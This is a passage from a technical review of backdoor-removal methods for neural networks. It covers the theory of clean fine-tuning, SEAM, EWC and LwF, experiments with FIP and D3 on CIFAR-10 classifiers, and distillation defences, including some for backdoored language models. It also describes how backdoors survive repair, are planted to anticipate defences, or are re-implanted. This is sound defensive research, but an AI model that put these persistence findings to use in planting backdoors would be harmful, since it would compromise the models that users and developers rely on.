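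Under stronger assumptions, plain clean training is certain to work. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, assume that the losses are strongly convex, which means that they curve upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction. The clean loss then has a single lowest point, and training on clean data leads there from any starting position, including a backdoored model. If the clean and poisoned losses have the same minimum curvature σ, the number of steps needed to come within a distance ε of that point is

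αγ / (εσ)

where α is the poisoned share of the original data and γ limits how sharply the poisoned loss can curve. Twice the poison takes twice as many steps.

Large networks do not satisfy this assumption. They usually have many directions in which the clean loss is flat, and a backdoor can persist along any of them. Li and colleagues saw backdoors fade in real image networks, but they fine-tuned them on pictures that changed a little at each update, for example by a further four degrees of rotation. Such changes keep producing errors for the network to correct. Clean examples that resemble the original training data produce fewer errors.

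### Forgetting in a linearised network

SEAM, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose in *Selective Amnesia*, is designed to create large errors on purpose. It first trains the model on clean inputs with random wrong labels, so that the model forgets both its legitimate task and any backdoor. It then restores the legitimate task with correct labels. Their explanation of why this should work relies on the neural tangent kernel, a way of treating a network as a linear model for small weight changes:

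f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ_0) + φ(x) · (θ − θ_0)

The features φ(x) are the gradients of the network's output with respect to each weight, computed at θ_0 and then held fixed. The kernel is the inner product φ(x) · φ(x′). It measures the overlap between two inputs, meaning how much the network's outputs on them depend on the same weights in the same way.

Let Φ contain the features of all the training inputs, one input per row. The residual r is the list of gaps between the new labels and the old model's outputs on those inputs. Training to the end changes the output on any input x, triggered or not, by

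Δf(x) = φ(x) Φᵀ (ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹ r

where λ is a small constant that keeps the weight changes moderate. Zhu and colleagues define forgetting as the square of this change, added up over the test inputs. The formula shows two ways in which clean training can fail to affect a backdoor. If the model already gives the right answers, r is close to zero. If the triggered input shares no features with the training inputs, φ(x)Φᵀ is zero and even a large residual has no effect.

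Correct and wrong labels differ in the residual they leave. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, a correct label leaves a residual of 0.01 for that class, while a wrong label leaves −0.99, which is 99 times as large in magnitude. An accurate model therefore has little left to learn from correct labels.

Zhu and colleagues claim that, for a given set of clean training inputs, random wrong labels cause the most forgetting possible on any input. This does not follow, because the change in the output is linear in the residual, so contributions from different training examples can cancel. Suppose two clean examples have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a triggered input has features (1, −1). With λ = 0, residuals of 0.6 and 0.6 change the triggered output by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Residuals of 0.6 and 0 change it by 0.6, although the overall residual is smaller.

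The paper's appendix proves only that a lower and an upper bound on forgetting both increase with the length of the residual. Forgetting itself can still fall while both bounds rise. The lower bound requires the matrix φ(x)Φᵀ to be symmetric and non-singular. For one triggered picture and a thousand training pictures, this matrix is a single row of a thousand numbers, so it is neither, and the only lower bound that holds for every residual is zero.

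The proof also doesn't depend on the labels being random. It uses only the residual at the class the model currently predicts, which is the same for any wrong label. Suppose a defender relabels every clean picture as "truck", which happens to be the planted answer. Nearly all the residuals would be as large as possible, yet training would make the model give the planted answer more often. Random labels avoid this by spreading the wrong answers over all the classes. They probably do cause a lot of forgetting in most cases, and in a small test by Zhu and colleagues, both clean accuracy and attack success fell almost to zero as the share of wrong labels rose. But the theory does not show that random labels maximize forgetting.

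The linear model also does not easily explain SEAM's recovery stage. Zhu and colleagues argue that training on correct labels restores the legitimate task but not the backdoor, because triggered inputs overlap little with clean ones. But the forgetting stage also trains on clean inputs, so in the linear model it can change the backdoor only through that same overlap.

If both stages used the same inputs and fitted their labels exactly, the wrong labels would make no difference to the final result. The forgetting stage has the residual (wrong labels − old outputs), and the recovery stage has the residual (correct labels − wrong labels). These add up to (correct labels − old outputs), the residual of ordinary clean fine-tuning, and because the features are fixed, the final weights are also the same. SEAM avoids exact cancellation by using different inputs in the two stages and stopping each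 stage early. Any advantage it has over plain fine-tuning must come from the different inputs, from early stopping, or from changes in the features, which the linear model ignores.

### A condition for complete removal

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the same linear model to ask what training would remove a backdoor completely. In their setup, a network first learns the clean task, reaching weights θ_c, then learns the backdoor, reaching θ_b, and finally undergoes removal training, reaching θ_u. Removal is complete if the final network gives the same outputs as the clean network on both clean and triggered inputs.

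In practice, a network usually learns the clean task and the backdoor together. The paper argues that the order doesn't matter, because earlier work found the two tasks' gradients to be nearly orthogonal. It tests this by training a network with a BadNets backdoor in both orders and on both tasks at once. Clean accuracy and attack success were similar each time, but each stage included a few examples from the other task, so this was not a strict test of independence.

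In the linear model, complete removal requires

φ(x) · (θ_u − θ_c) = 0

for every clean and triggered input x. Zhu, Wei and colleagues derive two conditions for the removal task from this. It should run directly against the backdoor, so that its weight change is −(θ_b − θ_c), and it should be orthogonal to the clean task, so that it does not disturb the legitimate skill. They describe these conditions as necessary, but the equation allows other solutions. The final weights may differ from θ_c in any direction that has no effect on either kind of input.

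In this theory, clean data may not be enough to remove a backdoor. If the clean task is orthogonal to the backdoor, then φ(x) · (θ_b − θ_c) = 0 for every clean input x. Clean training changes the weights only by combinations of these clean features φ(x), so it never moves them along the backdoor direction θ_b − θ_c. The same orthogonality that would let a defender remove the backdoor without damaging the clean task therefore prevents ordinary clean fine-tuning from removing it.

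The defender therefore needs training inputs that behave like triggered ones. Because the defender does not know the trigger, Zhu, Wei and colleagues search for inputs that a clean model would classify correctly but the backdoored model assigns to the planted class, then train on them with the correct labels. They also add an EWC penalty, with Fisher information computed from clean data, to preserve performance on the clean task.

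They acknowledge that some backdoors are not orthogonal to the clean task, especially those whose poisoned examples have plausible labels. Clean training can have some effect on such a backdoor, but removing it may also reduce accuracy on clean data.

### Limits of the linear model

Linearisation is most reliable when the weights stay close to their starting point. SEAM deliberately moves them a long way, as does any defender who raises the learning rate to remove a backdoor. As the weights move, the features φ(x) change. Clean training may then affect weights it could not affect at first, or inputs that once shared features may no longer share them. The condition for complete removal depends even more on fixed features, because it assumes they stay the same through all three stages.

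The linear model also predicts how outputs change, but an attack's success depends on which output is highest. A triggered picture may lose much of its score for "truck" and still be classified as a truck. This helps explain why a backdoor's initial strength mattered so much in Zhan and colleagues' experiments.

A model can also forget, as SEAM's theory measures it, without losing the backdoor. A triggered picture of a cat still looks like a cat apart from the trigger, so training on clean pictures of cats will change the model's output on it. Some or all of that change may come from the cat's ordinary features, leaving the trigger's effect intact.

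### An example with two weights

A linear model with two weights shows what the methods do without any linearisation error. This one is invented for illustration and isn't evidence of how often each outcome occurs in real networks. It multiplies two features by the weights (1, −3) and adds the results. Its one clean example has features (1, 0.2) and a correct output of 1. The trigger adds 1 to the second feature, so the second weight is the trigger weight, and the backdoor lowers the output by 3.

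On the clean example, the model outputs 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which leaves a residual of 0.6. With the trigger, the features are (1, 1.2) and the output is −2.6. The training loss is half the squared error. The table shows each method's result after training until the weights converge.

| Training | Weights | Clean output | Triggered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, −3 | 0.40 | −2.60 |
| Plain gradient descent | 1.58, −2.88 | 1.00 | −1.88 |
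| LwF, λ = 1 | 1.29, −2.94 | 0.70 | −2.24 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 1.20, −2.00 | 0.80 | −1.20 |
| EWC, new label fitted exactly | 1.30, −1.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so the first weight moves five times as far as the trigger weight. The error on clean data falls to zero, but the trigger still lowers the output by 2.88. The triggered output rises by 0.72, mostly because the first weight has changed.

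LwF adds a second target, the old output of 0.4. With equal weighting, the model settles halfway between 0.4 and 1, so it fits half the residual and both weights move half as far. In any linear model with squared error, LwF divides every weight change by 1 + λ without altering its direction. In this example, plain gradient descent would pass through the same weights on its way to fitting the label, so LwF has the same effect as stopping early. The trigger weight caused the clean error, so preserving part of the old output leaves some of that error in place and corrects the weight less, which slows forgetting of the backdoor.

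EWC changes the direction in which the weights move. For this model, the Fisher information of each weight is the square of its feature, which gives 1 for the first weight and 0.04 for the trigger weight. The penalty for moving the trigger weight is therefore 25 times smaller than for moving the first weight by the same amount. In the last row of the table, the model has to fit the new label exactly, and the penalty determines how much each weight changes. The solution with the smallest penalty raises the first weight by 0.3 and the trigger weight by 1.5, which halves the effect of the trigger.

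This diversion happens because EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. The full matrix would penalize only changes in the clean output, so in this example it would give the same result as LwF, a trigger weight of −2.94.

The diversion also takes time. With a learning rate of 0.1, all the methods reach the same weights, (1.06, −2.988), after the first step. After 40 steps, plain gradient descent has nearly finished, but EWC with λ = 1 has moved the trigger weight only to about −2.76 on its way to −2, and it needs several hundred steps to settle. A very large λ prevents the diversion. At λ = 24, EWC moves the trigger weight no further than plain gradient descent does, but it corrects less than a tenth of the clean error.

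None of the methods works if the second clean feature is exactly 0. The clean output is then already 1, so there is no residual. If the correct output were 1.6, the residual would again be 0.6, but only the first weight would change, even with EWC, which puts no penalty on the trigger weight here. The same can happen in a real network if a unit responds to the trigger and outputs zero on every clean input. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would still reduce the trigger weight, but slowly. With a decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.01, it would shrink by about 5% in 10,000 steps.

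More varied clean data can help. Suppose we add a second clean example with features (1, −0.1) and a correct output of 1. The only weights that fit both examples are (1, 0), so plain gradient descent eventually removes the backdoor completely, as Li and colleagues predict for strongly convex losses. At a learning rate of 0.1, using the average loss over the two examples, halving the trigger weight takes about 300 steps. The clean loss is almost flat in that direction, so a defender who stopped when clean accuracy looked good would leave most of the backdoor in place.

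Clean training can also strengthen the backdoor. If the correct output for the single clean example with features (1, 0.2) is −0.2 instead, the residual becomes −0.6 and every change reverses. The trigger weight goes to −3.12 with plain gradient descent, −3.06 with LwF and −4.5 with EWC when the new label is fitted exactly. EWC again moves the trigger weight furthest, this time in the wrong direction, because its penalty on changing that weight is small. The direction of the change depends on the clean labels and on how the clean examples use the weight.

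## Experiments on image classifiers: clean fine-tuning, forced forgetting and weight penalties

Most of the evidence on removing backdoors comes from small image classifiers, which researchers can train, poison and repair within a few hours. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and the usual network is ResNet-18 or a similar one. In most of the experiments below, poisoned images made up 10% of the training set and the defender had no information about the trigger.

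### Plain clean fine-tuning

In 2024, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor on 2,500 clean images, 5% of the training set. They took the models and settings from BackdoorBench.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Clean accuracy before / after | Attack success before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 91.3% / 90.0% | 95.0% / 1.5% |
| Input-aware | different pattern for each picture | 90.7% / 93.1% | 98.3% / 1.7% |
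| SIG | faint stripes | 84.5% / 90.8% | 98.3% / 2.4% |
| WaNet | slight warping of the picture | 91.3% / 93.5% | 89.7% / 17.1% |
| SSBA | near-invisible pattern for each picture | 92.9% / 92.1% | 97.9% / 74.8% |
| LF | smooth, low-frequency pattern | 93.2% / 92.4% | 99.3% / 78.4% |
| Blended | second image mixed faintly into the picture | 93.5% / 92.8% | 99.9% / 96.1% |

The average attack success rate after fine-tuning was 38.9%, but no single backdoor had a rate close to that. Whether the trigger is fixed does not explain the differences between backdoors. Blended, which uses one fixed trigger, survived almost intact, while Input-aware, whose trigger changes with every image, nearly stopped working.

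Wei and colleagues argue that backdoors survive when fine-tuning stops too close to the old weights, but their table fits this explanation only partly. In their separate runs on all the available clean data, the Input-aware and WaNet backdoors survived with a low backdoor loss. In the table, fine-tuning on far fewer pictures largely removed both. More clean data evidently doesn't guarantee better removal, though the two sets of runs may also have differed in learning rate or length.

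*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result for the Blended attack, with the same type of network, dataset and share of poisoned pictures as in Wei and colleagues' experiment. Plain fine-tuning on 500 clean pictures, with 125 passes at a learning rate of 0.01, cut attack success from 100% to 4.8%. Clean accuracy fell by 5.0 points, compared with 0.7 points in Wei and colleagues' experiment. The larger drop suggests that the weights moved further, which would help to remove the backdoor. But the two groups may also have planted triggers of different strength, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

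Other experiments varied the learning rate directly. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) proposed a schedule with a high peak, recommending 0.1 for users with enough clean data. With a fifth of the fine-tuning set, this schedule cut the attack success of a Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 to 4.4%, but it worked less well with a tenth. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) describes TSBD, which resets suspicious weights and then fine-tunes the network. Fine-tuning at a rate of 0.001 gave the best clean accuracy but left strong backdoors such as Blended and LF in place. A rate of 0.1 badly reduced clean accuracy, and 0.01 gave the best balance.

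The gains in clean accuracy in the table are also misleading. Xu and colleagues traced the gains on WaNet and Input-aware to a fault in BackdoorBench's training settings. The learning rate is normally lowered during training, which improves the final accuracy. For these two backdoors and one other, the settings schedule the first reduction for pass 100 of a 100-pass run, so it never happens. The models are therefore undertrained at the start of fine-tuning, which then completes their training.

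Xu and colleagues confirmed this by changing only the schedule, using twins without a working backdoor. With the faulty schedule, fine-tuning and two related defences raised the accuracy of the WaNet twins by an average of 1.84 points. With the normal schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. For the BadNets twins, accuracy fell by 0.50 points with the normal schedule and rose by 2.08 with the faulty one. Of the 48 defence papers they read, two rely on such undertrained models to claim that a backdoor can be removed without reducing accuracy, and the TSBD paper is one of them.

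The amount of clean data affects how much accuracy a model loses to a defence, as well as whether the defence succeeds. Xu and colleagues also ran fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean inputs barely activate and then fine-tunes the rest, on models without a backdoor. Clean accuracy fell by 3.79 points when they used 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points when they used all of it. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) concludes that reliable removal still depends heavily on having adequate clean data.

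### SEAM: forget everything, then relearn the task

Zhu and colleagues published SEAM in 2022. In practice, its forgetting and relearning steps run as follows:

1. Give each picture in a small clean set a random wrong label, and train on these labels. Draw new wrong labels for each pass, and stop once accuracy on the set's true labels falls below a threshold, which is 20% for ten classes.
2. Train on a separate clean set with correct labels until accuracy returns to 97% of its original value.

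Zhu and colleagues tested the first step on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, with the trigger in 2,500 of the 50,000 training pictures. The network had a clean accuracy of 92% and an attack success rate of 99%. They retrained it ten times from the same starting point, each time for one pass over 1,000 clean pictures in batches of 256, or only four weight updates. The first run had 100 wrong labels, and each later run had 100 more, up to 1,000. As the number of wrong labels rose, clean accuracy and attack success both fell, almost to zero by the last run.

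Random guessing would give a clean accuracy of 10%, so a model that scores close to zero must still be able to tell the classes apart in order to avoid the right answer systematically. This helps explain why relearning is quick. It also means the test is not evidence of selective forgetting. Attack success fell slightly faster than clean accuracy, but both skills were gone by the end, so any selectivity has to come from the second step.

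For the full procedure, Zhu and colleagues report a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (clean accuracy after − attack success after) / clean accuracy before

In the invented example of the "truck" backdoor, treatment C has a fidelity of (92.5 − 2)/94, or 96%. Treatment A, which left the backdoor in place, scores about −0.5%, and treatment B, which destroyed the model, scores 11%. A middling score may mean that the backdoor survived or that the model was damaged. A defence also scores higher if it starts with an undertrained model. For example, plain fine-tuning of the Input-aware classifier in the table above would score 101%.

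SEAM used 50 images for forgetting and 5,000 for relearning. It cut the attack success rate of one CIFAR-10 backdoor in a ResNet-18 from 100% to 2.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.1%. The next table gives fidelity for a second backdoor in a ResNet-18, with different amounts of clean data. Attention distillation, a teacher-student method, belongs with the distillation experiments.

| Method | Clean data equal to 10% of training set | 1% | 0.1% |
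|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 96.2% | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| Attention distillation | 81.2% | 56.4% | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuning the last two layers | 44.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Continued training on clean data | 40.1% | not reported | not reported |

With 0.1% of the data, about five pictures per class, SEAM does much better than attention distillation. The table does not compare SEAM with fine-tuning on so little data. The fine-tuning baseline is also weak, since it updates only the last two layers.

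Zhu and colleagues ran a larger test on image models from TrojAI, a competition organized by the US standards agency NIST, again with clean data equal to about 0.1% of the training set. SEAM's average fidelity was between 87% and 90% in the two image rounds, compared with 71% and 73% for fine-pruning. SEAM took an average of 39 seconds per model, while fine-pruning took about 35 minutes.

SEAM works quickly because the forgetting step changes much of the network only slightly. In a VGG-16, the early layers changed little and the layers near the output changed most. The surviving features help the network recover its accuracy. SEAM restored a backdoored ResNet-18 to 91.4% accuracy using correctly labelled data equal to a tenth of CIFAR-10, while a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the same amount reached 71.8%.

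SEAM did less well against some other backdoors. When the attacker had made the network's internal layers represent triggered and clean pictures similarly, SEAM left an attack success rate of about 22%. The rate was between 43% and 60% for "natural" backdoors, which are patterns that act as triggers although nobody planted them. Relearning on pictures from outside the training set lowered this to between 29% and 34%. The relearning data must also be free of triggers. One triggered picture in 5,000 lowered average fidelity from 98.2% to 95.2%, and 50 lowered it to 65%. Zhu and colleagues describe SEAM as suppressing a backdoor rather than removing every trace of it.

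Neither Karim and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues included SEAM in their comparisons, so how it compares with later methods is uncertain. Forced forgetting is still used, but for a different purpose. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, describe two later methods that make a network forget in order to find the parts that hold the backdoor. RNP then prunes those neurons, while TSBD looks for the weights that change most during forgetting.

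### Fisher-guided purification: hold the important weights

Karim and colleagues' method, FIP, keeps a penalty on weight changes throughout the repair. It minimizes

L_cl(θ) + η_F Tr(F(θ)) + (η_r/2) Σ F_bd,i (θ_i − θ_bd,i)²

L_cl is again the clean loss, and θ_bd is the backdoored model's weights. The last term is almost the same as the EWC penalty. The program computes the Fisher information F_bd,i once, on clean images, before the repair begins, so the penalty barely constrains weights that matter only for triggered inputs.

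The middle term is meant to remove the backdoor. Tr(F(θ)) is the sum of the Fisher information of all the weights in the current model, and approximates the total curvature of the loss. Lowering it pushes the model towards a flat region, where small changes in the weights have little effect on the loss. The constants η_F and η_r, which are 0.001 and 5 on CIFAR-10, set the strength of their respective terms. The fast version of the method changes only the singular values of each layer, a short list of numbers that scale the layer's main directions. In one example, this reduces the number of trained values from 819,200 to 256.

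Karim and colleagues chose this approach because they found that backdoored models sit in sharper regions of the loss than clean models do. For a BadNets model, the largest curvature fell from 574 to 2.8 after the repair. However, they include triggered pictures with their true labels in the loss. A backdoored model gets almost all of these wrong and a repaired one gets most of them right, so we should expect some fall in curvature however the repair works. This makes the result weaker support for the approach than it appears.

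The removal results are strong in any case. On CIFAR-10 with 500 clean pictures, FIP reduced attack success to 1.9% for BadNets and 0.4% for Blended, and lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 and 1.9 points respectively. It lowered the accuracy of a classifier without a backdoor by 1.1 points. On ImageNet, it reduced attack success by an average of 95.4 points across eleven backdoors and clean accuracy by 2.4. FIP still worked to some extent with ten pictures, one per class, which left BadNets at 7.4% attack success and 83.8% clean accuracy.

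A model with a low attack success rate can still misclassify triggered pictures. After FIP, the SIG backdoor succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the model classified only 55% of the triggered pictures correctly, compared with about 86% of clean pictures. The trigger's stripes therefore still lowered its accuracy.

### Distance-driven detoxification: leave the old weights behind

Wei and colleagues' method, D3, rewards distance from the backdoored weights. It minimizes

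−‖θ_s − θ_bd,s‖ + λ max(0, L_cl(θ) − ε)

θ_s is a chosen subset of the weights, which in these networks is the final linear layer. The first term falls as these weights move away from their old values. The second is zero while the clean loss is below ε, and λ sets the strength of the penalty above it. With the default ε of 0.1, the penalty starts when the model's typical confidence in the correct answer drops below about 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning would keep lowering the clean loss below ε, but D3 allows a loss of up to ε so that the weights can move further.

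The method keeps the overall size of the chosen weights fixed so that rescaling alone cannot increase their distance from the compromised values. It measures distance on only one part of the network, because moving all the weights far away could make the model overfit the small clean set. According to Song and colleagues, the method in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) had already moved the classifier weights away from their compromised values. *Feature Shift Tuning* also criticizes earlier research for rarely testing fine-tuning on models trained with a low share of poisoned data.

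D3 did well where plain fine-tuning had failed, reducing attack success on the same models to 0.2% for Blended, 1.3% for LF, and below 1% for BadNets, WaNet and Input-aware. Clean accuracy averaged 92.3% across these five attacks, the same as after plain fine-tuning. When only 1% of the training data was poisoned, D3 reduced attack success to 1.3% or less for the three backdoors tested. It also worked with 2,500 pictures from an image generator, reducing attack success to 1.1% or less.

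In another experiment, the attacker anticipated the defence and planted the backdoor in a flatter region of the loss. In the most extreme setting, BadNets' attack success rate was 71% after plain fine-tuning and 1.2% after D3. Against an attacker who had anticipated FIP's flatness term, FIP left BadNets with a 7.0% attack success rate and the model with 85.7% clean accuracy. Because the two attacks differed, these figures cannot be used to rank D3 and FIP.

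More recent work has found accuracy losses in single classes that these averages hide. In 2026, Song and colleagues applied D3 to an Input-aware backdoor in a classifier for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Afterwards, attack success was 0.05% and overall clean accuracy was 0.72 points higher, but in each of three repetitions the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points. A loss of that size in one class lowers overall accuracy by only about a quarter of a point, which gains in other classes can offset.

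They also found large losses in single classes with other repair methods. The affected class was not always the attacker's target, and it changed from one repair to the next, so a defender could not know in advance which class to check. The overall gain may not come from D3 either, since Input-aware is one of the backdoors whose benchmark models start out undertrained.

### What the preservation terms contribute

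FIP holds weights near their old values and D3 drives them away, but both try to change the model a great deal without disturbing the clean task. FIP's penalty is strong only for weights that affect the answers to clean inputs. In the earlier example with two weights, EWC with λ = 1 even finished further from the starting point than plain gradient descent, at a distance of 1.02 against 0.59. D3 pushes on only one layer and still has to keep the clean loss low.

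Karim and colleagues run ablations that switch off one term of FIP at a time to show what each part does. The averages below cover the seven CIFAR-10 backdoors for which they report results for every version.

| Version | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 99.9% | 91.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.0% | 87.4% |
| EWC-like penalty only | 4.4% | 89.9% |
| Flatness term only | 1.3% | 86.9% |
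| Both terms | 1.4% | 89.6% |

Adding the EWC-like penalty to the flatness term raises clean accuracy by 2.7 points and leaves attack success practically unchanged. The 0.1-point difference in attack success is not meaningful, because the paper lists FIP's result for SIG as 0.12% in one table and 0.92% in another. So in the full method, the penalty repairs the damage that the flatness term does to the clean task, which makes the stronger treatment practical, but it does not remove the backdoor.

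The version with only the EWC-like penalty beats plain fine-tuning on both measures, so an EWC-like penalty computed on clean pictures need not protect a backdoor. The penalty may remove some of the backdoor by diverting changes into the trigger weights, as in the two-weight example, but this comparison can't establish that because the two versions also differ in other ways. Plain fine-tuning changed every weight over 125 passes, while the ablated versions of FIP changed only the singular values. A fair test would compare the same method with and without the penalty.

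The ablation compares one penalty strength with no penalty, so it does not test whether a much stronger penalty would start to preserve the backdoor. D3's results suggest that too much preservation can have this effect. D3's preservation term limits the clean loss, and Wei and colleagues varied the term's weight λ over a wide range. The averages are for BadNets, Blended and WaNet.

| λ | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Attack success, Blended only |
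|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 92.4% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 9.4% | 23.4% |

An increase from 1 to 10 raises clean accuracy by two points with almost no increase in attack success. An increase from 30 to 40 adds less than 0.1 points and quadruples the average attack success. Tightening the limit ε has a similar but much milder effect. Average attack success was 0.8% at ε = 0 and 0.2% at ε = 0.5, and clean accuracy differed by 0.4 points.

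Of the results in the table, a defender can measure only clean accuracy, and so would choose λ = 40, the worst setting for removing the backdoor. Wei and colleagues' default of 10 works well for the backdoors they planted, but a defender cannot check whether it suits a different one.

Xu and colleagues found the same difficulty with ANP, a method that prunes neurons sensitive to small changes in their weights. The benchmark picks ANP's pruning threshold using attack success on the test set. When they used a rule that did not rely on attack success, ANP lowered the clean accuracy of models without a backdoor by 6.44 points instead of 2.49.

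### How far the results carry

Small classifiers are good for controlled comparisons because a researcher can train the same network with and without poisoned pictures, repeat each run with different random seeds and change one term of a defence at a time. Xu and colleagues could find the scheduling fault only because retraining took little compute. These experiments can also refute general claims. Blended's 96.1% attack success rate after fine-tuning is enough to show that clean fine-tuning on 5% of the data does not reliably remove backdoors, even if it removes BadNets every time in the same benchmark.

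Averages over seven or fourteen familiar backdoors are much less useful for predicting whether a defence will work on the one unknown backdoor a defender faces. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, recommends tests on several types of network, on datasets from simple digits to ImageNet, and on triggers planted in different ways. It also recommends equal tuning effort for every method, repeated runs, tests on models that no one has attacked, and tests against an attacker who knows about the defence. FIP's evaluation covers more of this range than SEAM's or D3's, with tests on video, three-dimensional shapes and translation as well as images.

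Familiar triggers may also be easier to remove because many of them overlap little with the legitimate task. Zhu, Wei and colleagues report that existing defences are weaker when the overlap is greater. They also found that after three recent defences, a few more passes of training with a small number of poisoned images brought attack success back above 80% in most cases, while the same training largely failed to implant the backdoor in clean models.

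## Experiments that use distillation to remove a backdoor

A defender who uses distillation has to choose a teacher, the student's starting weights and the inputs that both models receive. LwF uses the suspect model as both the teacher and the student's starting point, and compares teacher and student only on new data.

Each defence below changes at least one of these choices. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) briefly fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model and uses the copy as the teacher. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) chooses its teacher the same way but compares the two networks in more detail. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses the suspect model itself as the teacher and randomises part of the student.

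Other defences use a separate model as the teacher. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) train a small clean language model to teach a larger backdoored one. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with descriptions. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) study unwanted skills rather than backdoors, and start the student from random weights. *TMT* (2026), which concerns robot controllers, and *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) use the same teacher and starting point as LwF but add inputs that contain the trigger.

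| Method | Teacher | Student's starting weights | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | Suspect model | Suspect weights | New data |
| Attention distillation: Li, Lyu and colleagues; Xia and colleagues | Suspect model after brief fine-tuning | Suspect weights | Clean labelled pictures |
| Cleansing without labels: Pang and colleagues | Suspect model | Suspect weights, about 20% randomised | Clean unlabelled pictures |
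| Weak-to-strong: Zhao and colleagues | Small clean language model | Suspect weights | Clean labelled text |
| CLIP-guided: Xu, Yang and colleagues | CLIP | Suspect weights | Training pictures flagged as possibly poisoned |
| Unlearn, then distil: Lee and colleagues | Model trained to suppress a skill | Random, or suppressed weights mixed with noise | Text covering wanted and unwanted skills |
| Paired inputs: *TMT*; *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Suspect model | Suspect weights | Clean inputs, with and without the trigger |

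These designs suggest that a cleaner teacher or starting the student from fresh weights removes the backdoor, rather than the distillation loss itself. A first check is the earlier example with two weights, where the suspect model has weights (1, −3), the second weight carries the backdoor, and the output on the clean example is 0.4 instead of the correct 1. Suppose the student trains only to match its teacher's output, without labels.

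| Design | Final weights |
|---|---|
| Suspect teacher, suspect start, clean input | 1, −3 |
| Clean teacher | 1.58, −2.88 |
| Trigger weight reset to 0 at the start | 0.42, −0.12 |
| Other weight reset to 0 at the start | 0.96, −2.81 |
| Triggered input added, with the teacher's clean output as its target | 0.40, 0 |

In the first row, the student already agrees with its teacher, so training changes nothing. A clean teacher only supplies the correct answer, 1, so it does no more than ordinary fine-tuning on a correct label. Reinitializing the student removes the backdoor if it resets the right weight. Showing the student the trigger removes the backdoor completely, even though the teacher and the starting weights are both suspect. In this model, the inputs matter at least as much as the choice of teacher or starting weights.

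### The teacher

In attention distillation, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on a small clean set and freezes it. The original model then trains on the same pictures with the loss

L = L_cl + β Σ_l ‖ A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖ ‖

where the sum runs over a few layers l, and T and S stand for teacher and student. A is the layer's attention map. At each position in the picture, it adds up the squared activations of all the layer's channels, A = Σ_c F_c². Dividing by the length of the map means that only its pattern counts. In a network with the BadNets backdoor, the map of a triggered picture is brightest where the trigger is.

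Li, Lyu and colleagues trained for ten epochs on 5% of the training data, with an initial learning rate of 0.1. Two other groups later reran the method. The table compares average attack success rates after plain fine-tuning and after attention distillation. It also shows the backdoor against which distillation was least effective.

| Experiment | Fine-tuning | Attention distillation | Worst case for distillation |
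|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Lyu and colleagues, six backdoors | 37.4% | 7.2% | 19.6% |
| Xia and colleagues, CIFAR-10, six backdoors | 6.3% | 5.7% | 11.8% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, six backdoors | 21.3% | 11.3% | 52.7% |
| Pang and colleagues, traffic signs, six backdoors | 54.9% | 31.8% | 96.6% |
| Pang and colleagues, ten ImageNet classes, four backdoors | 1.7% | 1.6% | 2.7% |

Xia and colleagues built their method to reduce the attack success that remains after attention distillation, which they call "non-negligible". In their experiments, however, fine-tuning alone did almost as well as attention distillation. They gave the fine-tuning baseline ten more passes than the teacher had, so that it had as much training as the teacher and student together. Compared with this baseline, the attention term lowered attack success by only 0.6 points and clean accuracy by 0.3.

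Attention distillation's large failures are in Pang and colleagues' reruns, where it left 52.7% attack success for a backdoor whose poisoned pictures keep their correct labels, and 96.6% for striped triggers on traffic signs. These results may understate the method, because Pang and colleagues trained every defence for 100 passes. Li, Lyu and colleagues had warned that a student trained for as few as 20 passes starts to overfit to its partly cleaned teacher, and recommended stopping after about five. The method's advantage over fine-tuning is also uncertain, because the two may have run at different learning rates. Fine-tuning used 0.01, while attention distillation kept its released settings, and its original rate was ten times higher.

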